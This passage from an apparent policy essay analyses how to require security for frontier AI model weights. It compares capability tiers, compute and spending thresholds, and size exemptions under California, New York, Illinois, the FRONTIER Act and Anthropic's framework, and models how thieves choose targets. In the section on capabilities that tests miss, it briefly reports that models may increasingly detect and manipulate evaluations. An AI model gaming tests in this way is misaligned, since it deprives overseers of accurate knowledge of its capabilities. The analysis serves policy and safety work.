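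The proposal's six-month deadline for the agencies to publish all this looks optimistic. They would have to settle questions on which Google and Anthropic still disagree, and the proposal doesn't suggest which hazards call for which protection. It also slightly overstates the similarity to nuclear regulation. An engineer can calculate how much radioactive material is in a building, but nobody has an equivalent measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon.

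The American cyber benchmark, created under the executive order of June 2026, is further along and much less open. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency developed the review with no published criteria. The White House now intends to keep the framework secret. It would cover only top-tier American products and leave out lower-cost software, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*.

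A secret threshold works badly for weight security, because a company that doesn't know where the threshold is can't build SL4 defences before its model crosses it. Secrecy may be tolerable for a review shortly before release, because the government tells the company the result. De Mooy suggests following export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length that triggered a duty but kept its assessment methods classified. Developers would then know which capabilities bring stricter duties without seeing the test questions. That seems better for weight security, and keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model to look harmless on the test.

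### Classified contracts and cloud services

American industry has worked with tiered protection for decades. The government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Contractors who handle the information follow one set of federal rules. A ten-person machine shop and a company the size of Lockheed Martin both need a facility clearance, cleared staff, approved storage and government inspections if they store Secret drawings. A contractor of any size that never keeps classified material on its own premises doesn't need the approved storage.

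FedRAMP does something similar with cloud services. Its Low, Moderate and High levels depend on whether a breach would have limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic effects. The Revision 5 baselines require 156, 323 and 410 security controls for these levels respectively. A small provider that wants approval at High implements the same baseline as Amazon. Federal systems also take their overall level from the worst case, so a system is High if a breach of confidentiality would be catastrophic, even if an outage would do little harm. A rule for models needs the same principle, so that a model that is harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking goes in the tier for hacking.

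These cases show that a single rule can set requirements according to the damage at stake and still treat all organisations at the same level alike. They also support having someone other than the organisation that must comply assign the level. For example, an official, not the defence contractor, decides whether the contractor's drawings are Secret.

The comparison with classified information fails on grading. An official can read a document and judge what an enemy would learn from it, but a model's developers don't know everything it can do and may find out months after training. Classified information also usually arrives already labeled, so the contractor can have the right safe ready, but someone has to choose the protections for model weights before knowing what the model will be able to do.

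### Capabilities that tests miss

In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests finished three days late. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and it was probably right for the models of 2024.

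In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

A thief has advantages over the developer's testers here. The developer has perhaps a few weeks before release. Whoever steals the weights has as long as they like, can retrain the model for their own purposes and benefits from every new technique that researchers publish in the meantime. Google accepts that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says its tests should be conservative for that reason. (It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try harder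 than Google does.)

The usual reply is to add a safety margin, so that the developer treats a model near the threshold as having crossed it. But it is hard to know how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's early policy called for warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up short of a threshold. The company later acknowledged that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently, and it relied on rough estimates instead.

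A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by putting each new model in the strict tier unless its developer showed that it belonged lower, much as RAND suggested for models that nobody has assessed. This deals with missed capabilities better than any margin does. But as tests become less able to rule out dangerous capabilities, more models will stay in the strict tier because their developers can't prove they belong lower, and the rule will increasingly resemble a single high floor. Capability tiering saves money only while developers can convincingly show that some models can safely be given less protection.

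### Results that come too late

Even an accurate test may come too late. Google carries out its full assessment before a new model's first external release. It also monitors models throughout development and tries to apply protections early, but it may not formally decide a model's tier until the weights have existed for some time. If the model turns out to need SL4 and its weights have been kept at SL3, moving them to a more secure facility won't recover a copy that someone has already stolen.

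The remedy is to choose the level before training, based on a forecast. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed thresholds, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The thresholds would be defined partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Perplexity could help as an early warning because developers can predict it reasonably well from small training runs.

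Perplexity would be an unreliable basis for a legal tier on its own. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. And a company can use a perplexity forecast to predict that its next model will be much better than the last, but not that the model will cross the threshold for a particular dangerous skill, such as one in biology.

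That may be enough for choosing a security level. A company that expects a large jump can train the model at the level it would need if the jump turned out badly, then relax security if the tests are reassuring. A wrong forecast would then mean some months of unnecessary security. Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment, covering security among other things, before a company starts to train a new frontier model, which is early enough to be useful.

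### Developers who grade themselves

Under most current policies, the company that pays for stricter security also decides whether its model needs it, because it chooses the threshold and runs the tests. Even a company that doesn't cheat can get this decision wrong by interpreting ambiguous results in its own favor, and Anthropic says the results are getting more ambiguous.

Outsiders often can't see where developers set their capability thresholds. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had defined its thresholds. The company kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities of concern but shared it only with selected organisations. There are decent reasons not to publish such a list, but none for keeping it from a regulator. Practice also varies widely between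 developers. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall.

Almost everyone now proposes some form of outside testing. They disagree about what the tester should be able to do:

- OpenAI wants mandatory evaluations by CAISI but doesn't want it to approve or block releases, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, describes.
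- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body funded by industry and backed by the government. Models would at first go through it voluntarily and might later have to pass before deployment in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write risk-based standards and independent auditors to check them before release, reports MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.
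- Amodei would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability without matching security, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Only the last of these clearly fits weight security. A body that examines models shortly before release can stop a dangerous product, but by then the company has been storing the weights for weeks or months, and blocking the release doesn't make the weights harder to steal. For a capability tier to work, the outside check has to come before training, or at least before internal use, and someone has to be able to refuse permission at that point.

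This gives a regulator a lot of power, especially if the tests are secret. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted by thezvi, argues that a civilian agency should test mostly in the open, because a classified process could turn into a licensing system that nobody voted for. Publishing the thresholds and the required security levels would address much of that concern. A company could still dispute its test result, but it could not claim that the regulator had made up the rule for its case.

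### Training compute as a stand-in

A trigger based on training compute avoids the problem of testing in advance, and an outsider can check the compute a developer reports against the chips it has. But as training methods improve, models need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover each year.

How quickly this happens is uncertain. The eight-month halving time that RAND's researchers cite comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), who gave a range of about five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. If *h* is the halving time in months, the compute needed after *t* months is the original amount multiplied by 2^(−*t*/*h*). For a capability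 that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the estimates give:

| Halving time | Improvement per year | Compute needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 months | 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

Under every estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the model after two years. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would still catch it at the two slower rates but not at the two faster ones. Whether a law written today with the lower threshold would cover the same danger in 2028 therefore depends on which estimate is right.

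The estimate by Ho and colleagues also rests on data that ends in 2023. Developers now improve performance considerably by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and that computation doesn't count as training. A compute threshold can therefore miss a capable model even if it assumes the correct halving time.

Compute works better as a first filter. A law could require anyone who trains above a fairly low amount to test the model, and base the required security level on the results. The amount would have to fall over time, which would gradually bring in smaller developers, many with harmless models. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* suggests how to keep their costs low. A developer well behind the frontier would run inexpensive tests and take on stricter duties only if its models exceeded a fixed point, such as the general capability of the best models in early 2024, or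 came near the hazardous scores. Fixing the date is useful because a threshold defined as "near the frontier" rises as the leaders improve, and a model that could help with a bioweapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far behind.

Regulators would need to revise both the filter and the tests. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that Hassabis proposes updating the body's evaluations every quarter. A legislature can't work at that speed, so an agency would have to do it. Quarterly changes work much better for test questions than for security levels. A company that takes a year to build SL3 can't follow a requirement that changes every three months, and it may reasonably put off building anything if it thinks the threshold might move back up.

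## The case for lighter duties on smaller developers

Supporters of tiering requirements by developer size argue that a few large companies create most of the risk and can afford to reduce it, that newcomers need room to enter the market, and that regulators lack the staff to supervise everyone. The case can't rest on what a model can do, because a small developer gets the easier rule even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

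American lawmakers have largely accepted this argument. California, New York and Illinois apply their rules on weight security only to large developers, as does the leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Why a small company might get an easier rule

Training a frontier model is expensive, so most organisations that do it are large. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the bill, argues that Congress should focus on a handful of companies rather than regulate every AI developer in the same way (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A thief also has more opportunities at a large company than at a laboratory with 40 people and one computing cluster, because the company has more models, more copies of them in more buildings, and thousands of employees whom someone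 could bribe.

This is a good reason for a regulator to start with the largest companies, but a weaker reason to exempt a small company that has a frontier model, since a thief needs to steal only one copy.

The cost argument is that security burdens smaller developers more because much of the expense is fixed. A monitoring team or an isolated network costs roughly the same whatever the company's revenue. If a hypothetical security programme cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the programme, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The smaller company would have to raise more money or do less research, and if enough would-be competitors gave up, customers would have fewer developers to choose from.

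The compute trigger already spares nearly every start-up. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, or trains a modest one of its own, uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Adding a revenue threshold would help only companies that have trained a model on that scale but earn little. There can't be many of them, and each has a model worth stealing. Supporters could reply that these few companies are the ones that might challenge the leaders. That is the best version of the argument that lighter duties help new competitors enter the market, but it means accepting a less secure frontier model in return for more competition.

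The technology industry also invokes small companies when it argues against differing state laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, says inconsistent requirements can be especially costly for smaller businesses. That supports one national rulebook but not a size threshold, because a small developer could benefit from consistent rules even if they were strict.

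The shortage of regulators is evident in the FRONTIER Act, which gives most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A single line in the bill's definitions creates the position, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing outside assessors, and criteria for deciding which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. The office would also have to review every incident report from developers. The bill lets it charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

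An office like this could get to know five companies well or read paperwork from fifty, which is a good reason to inspect small developers less often. But limited capacity doesn't justify exempting them from security duties entirely, because a regulator can enforce a duty after a complaint or a break-in without visiting every company each year.

### Where the laws draw the line

The three state laws classify a company as a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and as a "large" one if it also has high revenue. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the technology-policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the states apply a revenue test only for the second category. The FRONTIER Act keeps both categories and adds a third for the very largest companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework has a single category of "covered developers".

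In every row below, a developer owes the duty only if it meets both the compute test and the test of revenue or spending.

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue or spending | What it requires for weights | Who owes the duty | Protection level or plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue a year | Cover weight security in a published safety framework | Large developers | Plan |
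| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue a year | Cover weight security in a published safety framework | Large developers | Plan |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue a year | Adopt safeguards against theft and tampering | Large developers | Safeguards, but no level |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending, each over three years | Publish and follow a plan that covers security for unpublished weights | Large and very large developers | Plan; a regulator sets minimum requirements |
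| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending, each per year | Run a security programme that matches the consequences of a breach | All covered developers | Duty to protect, but no level |

None of these rules requires a specific security level, such as SL3 for large developers and SL2 for small ones. Developers below the size threshold have no duty to secure weights. This exemption goes further than the arguments about cost and staffing can justify.

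Large developers also get a good deal of freedom. The FRONTIER Act requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company that promises SL2 and delivers it passes. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, needs a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough. That organisation must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it could approve fairly weak security for a very useful model.

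The regulator might be able to close part of this gap. The minimum requirements for safety plans must address every topic on the bill's list, including cybersecurity for unpublished weights, so a regulation could perhaps require SL3. But "minimum requirements" might equally mean a list of topics a plan has to discuss, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to choose a level. Even a regulation that required SL3 would not cover developers below the size threshold.

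Anthropic's framework sets a stronger duty. Besides running its security programme, a covered developer would have to test its defences regularly by trying to break in, and tell the government what kinds of weakness it found and whether it had fixed them. Evaluators and other outsiders with sensitive access to a covered model would need comparable security, which would cover some of the holders that the other rules miss. But the framework's standard, "scaled to the consequences of compromise", doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

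The federal thresholds changed over the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a company needed $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The July bill dropped the $50 million minimum for the lowest tier and based the large tier on spending.

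As a result, the federal bill and the state laws would cover different companies. A business with $600 million in revenue and $250 million in AI spending a year counts as large in California, but its three-year spending of $750 million is too low for the federal tier. A business with $60 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending a year would fall in the federal tier but doesn't count as large in California. If Congress replaced the state laws with the July bill, the first business would no longer have to plan for weight security, and the second would have to start.

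### Three developers with the same dangerous model

Three hypothetical developers have each used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that could help a skilled team develop a new pathogen. None has published its model's weights. Their finances have been steady for three years, and all operate in the three states.

| | Established firm | Laboratory with no revenue | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | None | $100 million |
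| Annual AI spending | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $200 million |
| State laws | Weight-security duty | Reports only | Reports only |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Weight-security plan, audit and outside assessment | Reports only | Reports only |
| Anthropic's framework | Security programme | Security programme | Nothing |

("Reports only" means that the developer has to publish some information when it releases a model and tell the government about serious incidents.)

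Every rule covers the established firm. Only Anthropic's framework requires the laboratory to protect its weights, and no rule requires the small firm to do so. How much these gaps weaken everyone's protection depends on whether thieves would seek out less protected developers. A security floor based only on training compute would cover all three developers.

The laboratory and the small firm fall outside the federal bill's large tier for different reasons. The laboratory spends $4.5 billion over three years, far more than the $1 billion required, but has no revenue. The small firm earns $300 million in that time, six times the revenue threshold, but spends only $600 million on AI. If it raised its spending to $350 million a year, it would spend $1.05 billion over three years and join the large tier.

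Much of this happens because a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. If either test were enough, the bill would cover both the laboratory and the small firm, but it would also treat any frontier developer that earns more than about $17 million a year as large, which would leave little of the exemption. Dropping the revenue test would be a smaller change that would bring in the laboratory and still leave out the small firm.

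The bill might cover the laboratory by accident, because it doesn't define gross revenues. At 4% interest, $2 billion in the bank earns $80 million a year. If interest counts, the laboratory exceeds the $50 million threshold without selling anything. Whether a rule about dangerous weights applies shouldn't depend on whether bank interest counts as revenue.

The laboratory and the small firm would still have some duties under the FRONTIER Act. Any frontier developer would have to report the theft of its weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The small firm would therefore have to report a theft even though it had no legal duty to prevent one. A prompt report could at least help the government warn others.

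The government would get even less warning under the state laws. Their definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If a criminal group copied the laboratory's weights but hadn't used them yet, the laboratory might have nothing to report. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report the theft itself, but only if they were covered, so the small firm wouldn't have to report one.

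The federal bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a power that applies to frontier developers of any size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could restrict or suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Such an order could stop the small firm from releasing its model. But the power covers development, deployment and internal use, and a model that nobody is using can still be stored on a poorly protected server.

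Copies of the weights held by other organisations are another gap. If the established firm gives its weights to an outside evaluator, the evaluator has no duty of its own under the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The firm's plan might promise to send copies only to secure places, but the evaluator's security would then depend on what the firm chose to write.

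All of this assumes the model is above the compute threshold. If the small firm used better methods to build an equally dangerous model with only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the state laws and the federal bill would not apply, and the firm wouldn't even have to report a theft. The same is true of the established firm's smaller models. Although it is one of the world's largest developers, the federal bill requires a plan only for the firm's frontier models, so a smaller model with the same biological capabilities could fall outside the plan.

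### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for triggers based on the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that regulators should focus on the large businesses that develop frontier AI rather than on individual models, and they suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. They think much of the risk comes from a company's conduct, including how it uses models internally and protects its secrets, and that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability.

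Security is one of the areas where this argument is strongest. A company doesn't vet its staff separately for each model, and an intruder who gets into its network may reach several models at once. A duty on the whole company could also cover the established firm's smaller models and untested internal variants. A company can tell from its accounts whether the duty applies, possibly years before it knows what its next model can do.

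The case for lighter duties does not require revenue to be the trigger. Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be very different from what a thief would gain by stealing a model's weights. A company that decides its best model is too dangerous to sell earns nothing from it, although the weights may be its most valuable asset. A laboratory may also have no revenue because it put all its effort into research.

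Revenue also lags behind model development, because a developer has to train a model, release it and find customers before earning money from it. California's test adds to the delay by using revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a company finishes a model in late 2026, releases it in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. It would become a large developer in January 2028, more than a year after the weights first existed. The FRONTIER Act recalculates every month using the previous three years, so it would count the revenue sooner, but still only after customers had paid.

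Which revenue the law counts also matters. The state laws use gross revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained a single frontier-scale model would be a large developer even if AI were a tiny part of its business. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, which is closer to the purpose but requires someone to decide how much of a software company's income comes from its AI features.

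A developer's revenue could be a reasonable factor in deciding whether it needs financial support or gets more time to comply, but it is a poor way to decide which model weights need protection.

### What a spending trigger adds

Spending is a better trigger than revenue because developers spend the money before the model exists. A spending test brings the laboratory with no revenue into Anthropic's framework, and would bring it into the FRONTIER Act if Congress dropped the revenue test. The bill counts development, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and security as AI spending, so a developer just below the threshold can cross it by spending more on security.

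Anthropic's threshold and the FRONTIER Act's are both $1 billion, but Anthropic's applies to spending in one year and the federal bill's to total spending over three, an average of about $333 million a year. A laboratory that spends $50 million a month would reach the bill's threshold after 20 months, but would never reach Anthropic's at that rate because it would spend only $600 million a year.

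Even the lower threshold can come too late. If that laboratory finishes training in month 12, its weights exist for eight months before its spending reaches $1 billion. It then has at least another 90 days to publish its plan, which may be enough time to write the plan but not to build SL3. If a rule required actual protection, companies would need notice well before they crossed the threshold.

A developer can also reach a dangerous capability without spending much. The compute needed to reach a given capability may halve every eight months. If costs fell at the same rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Total spending will probably fall more slowly, because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments. But a fixed spending threshold has the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold, because as costs fall, a small firm could reach a dangerous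 capability while staying below the threshold and keeping its lighter duties.

The FRONTIER Act would make this worse because it would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, and those improvements are a reason to lower them. An official who concluded that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress to change the law. Anthropic proposes a review of its criteria at least once a year and doesn't limit changes to one direction.

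A company might also structure its ownership or funding to stay below a spending threshold. The federal bill is meant to prevent this by counting affiliates' finances, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". It isn't clear that a subsidiary owned directly by a large company would count, though this is probably a drafting slip. An investor with a large minority stake wouldn't count if it doesn't control the laboratory. If a government or investor supplied computing power for free, the laboratory could argue that it had neither "paid" nor "incurred" the cost.

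Better drafting could fix most of these problems, but no test based on a developer's finances will cover a cloud host that only stores the weights. Covering the host requires a separate duty for anyone who has the weights.

### The federal bills at the start of December

Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act separately on 23 July, when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte, in September, hoped for a November hearing and said the pieces could become a single bill ready for a floor vote in December.

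Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill. She released a summary on 19 November but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The rewrite would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues mention no change to the size thresholds.

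The new Congress meets in January, with Democratic majorities in both houses and a Republican still in the White House. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

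The most important change for smaller developers may be to the part of the bill that overrides state law. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't name weight security, so a court might have to decide whether a state could still require SL3. Trahan's new version would allow stricter state laws. California could then lower or drop its revenue threshold and require the laboratory and the small firm to protect their weights, even if Congress continued to exempt them.

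## Whether an exemption defeats the rule

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a small firm with a dangerous model could keep it on poorly protected servers. This exemption would undo the protection the law requires of larger companies if a thief who couldn't get into them stole the small firm's model instead and could do the same things with it. The exemption may do little damage if the small firm's model is much weaker, or if the thief wants something that only one company has.

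### How separate efforts add up

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how each member's contribution to a good shared by a whole community affects the total. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same structures to computer systems. In the table, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* members, and *F* is the effective effort, which determines how safe everyone is.

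| Structure | Formula | Varian's example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | The strength of a city wall depends on the combined work of its builders |
| Weakest link | *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | The wall varies in height, and its lowest point decides whether it holds |
| Best shot | *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) | The city has several walls, and only the highest matters |

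For the public, weight theft looks most like a weakest-link problem, because one successful theft is enough to do the harm. Research on better security is closer to a best-shot problem, because if one company designs a chip that keeps weights encrypted and sells it to the others, nobody needs the second-best design.

Hirshleifer found that members come closer to contributing enough under a weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, although people usually mention weakest links as a reason for pessimism. Under this rule, each member can ruin the result for everyone, so nobody can shirk and rely on the rest. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who contributed in turn and, as the theory predicts, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

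This works less well when members differ. In Varian's model, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for the whole group, because the others gain nothing by exceeding it. In an invented example, five developers each value a secure system at 1, and the chance that it holds at effort *x* is 1 − *e*^(−*x*), so each extra unit of effort helps less than the last. A unit of effort costs four of them 0.05 each and the fifth, a small firm, 0.4. On their own, the four would choose a 95% chance that the system holds. The small firm stops at 60%, so the others stop there too. The level with the highest total net benefit for the five is 88%. The small firm would lose by moving to it, but the others would gain more than enough to compensate it.

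A law that required everyone to meet the 88% level would therefore make the group better off. If a size exemption excused the small firm because its costs are high, the group would stay at 60%, since that firm is the one holding the others back.

Varian's results also favour a stated standard over liability alone. If members pay for any failure they cause, those who expect compensation have too little reason to be careful. A court or legislature has to set a level of care and make those who fall below it pay. A standard also helps members coordinate. Without one, a group in which everyone does little can be as stable as a group in which everyone does a lot, because nobody benefits from being the only one to improve.

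Unlike a breach in a city wall, a break-in at one developer doesn't give the thief anyone else's weights. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a weakest-target game, in which the attacker hits the least protected member and leaves the others unharmed. Each member then tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and in almost every version of the game, members spend more than is best for the group.

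A developer's own losses follow this pattern, while the harm to the public follows the weakest-link pattern. A large company that considers only its own losses might therefore welcome a poorly protected rival, since the rival draws thieves away.

### A thief who chooses a target

These models leave out what the thief gains. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005), a paper on defending cities and buildings against terrorists, includes it. In that paper, the attacker can see how well the defender has protected each target and picks the one with the highest product of value and chance of success. Similarly, a thief seeking model weights would target the developer with the highest *p* × *v*, where *p* is the probability that the theft succeeds and *v* is what the weights are worth to the thief.

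In an invented example, there are four large developers and one small one. Before the rule, a theft succeeds with probability 0.5 at each large company and 0.6 at the small one. The rule cuts the probability to 0.05 at the large companies and exempts the small one, which stays at 0.6. A large company's model is worth 1 to a thief, and the harm to the public from any theft equals the value to the thief.

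| What the thief does | Expected loss with no rule | With the rule and the exemption | With the rule and no exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt; the small company's model is worth 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Makes one attempt; the small company's model is worth 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tries all five; every model is worth 1 | 0.975 | 0.674 | 0.226 |

If the small company's model is as good as the others, the thief was going there anyway, and the rule achieves nothing.

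If the small company's model is worth 0.4, the thief first prefers the large companies, where an attempt has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) at the small company. Once the rule cuts the expected value at the large companies to 0.05, the thief moves to the small one and the expected loss falls by about half. Theft becomes more likely, because an attempt now succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%, but the thief gets a less useful model.

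A thief who tries all five companies needs to succeed only once, since a second copy adds nothing. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.5⁴ × 0.4 with no rule, 0.95⁴ × 0.4 with the exemption and 0.95⁵ without it. Subtracting each from 1 gives the figures in the table. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If all five companies run the same faulty software, one discovery could give a thief access to all of them.

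So the damage from an exemption depends partly on how many attempts a thief can make. Bier assumes a single attack, because it might use up the attacker's resources or expose the attacker. That seems about right for a crime syndicate (OC3). A state's top-priority operation (OC5) can attack every developer, and a rule with an exemption still does some good against it. But the benefit is small for the effort, since the remaining risk is 67% and closing one gap would cut it to 23%.

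### Self-defeating, costly or harmless

If a thief makes only one attempt, whether the exemption defeats the rule depends on three values of *p* × *v*: *A* for the large companies before the rule, *B* for the large companies after it, and *E* for the exempt company.

- **Self-defeating (*E* is at least *A*).** The thief already preferred the exempt company, so the rule changes nothing.
- **Costly (*E* is between *B* and *A*).** The rule moves the thief to a less attractive target. The loss falls from *A* to *E*, when it could have fallen to *B*.
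- **Harmless (*E* is no more than *B*).** Even after the rule, the thief does at least as well at the large companies.

In the example, *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.05. With a 0.6 chance of success, the exemption is self-defeating if the exempt model is worth more than about 0.83, harmless if it is worth less than about 0.08, and harmful but not self-defeating in between. I suspect most real exemptions would fall in this wide middle range.

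Making the rule stricter for the large companies doesn't help once the thief has moved. If they cut their risk from 0.05 to 0.01, the expected loss in the middle case is still 0.24. Requiring SL4 of the leading companies and nothing of the rest could therefore waste the whole cost of going from SL3 to SL4 if the thief is free to choose a target.

Some thieves will give up instead of moving to another target. Bier adds an opportunity cost for the attacker, which can include the expense of the operation, the risk of retaliation and whatever else the attacker could have done. Suppose a thief won't attack for less than 0.3. Before the rule, attacking a large company was worth 0.5. Afterwards the best remaining target is the small company, which is worth only 0.24, so the thief doesn't attack and the exemption does no harm. A government can also raise the opportunity cost directly by punishing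 thieves and the states that employ them.

The rule can also increase the expected harm, because a model's value to an attacker may differ from the damage its theft would do. Suppose an industrial spy values a small biology company's model at only 0.5, but its release would do harm of 2, twice as much as a large company's model. Before the rule, the spy prefers the large companies (an expected gain of 0.5 against 0.3), and the expected harm is 0.5. After the rule, the spy targets the biology company, and the expected harm is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This requires a fairly specific combination of low value to the spy and high potential for harm, but it is easy to imagine a specialised model that few customers want and many people could misuse.

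Bier finds that it is often best to leave low-value targets undefended, and she criticises a formula that guaranteed every American state a minimum share of counter-terrorism money regardless of risk. Money spent on a target that nobody would attack is wasted, and it can push attackers towards something more valuable. This is a good argument for exempting weak models but not for exempting small companies, since the value of the target matters, not the size of its owner.

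She gives the example of a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those with more than 100 storeys get it. If terrorists respond by attacking buildings with 99 storeys, the public is hardly any safer. A revenue threshold of $500 million has the same problem if a company with revenue of $450 million has a model comparable to those of companies above the threshold.

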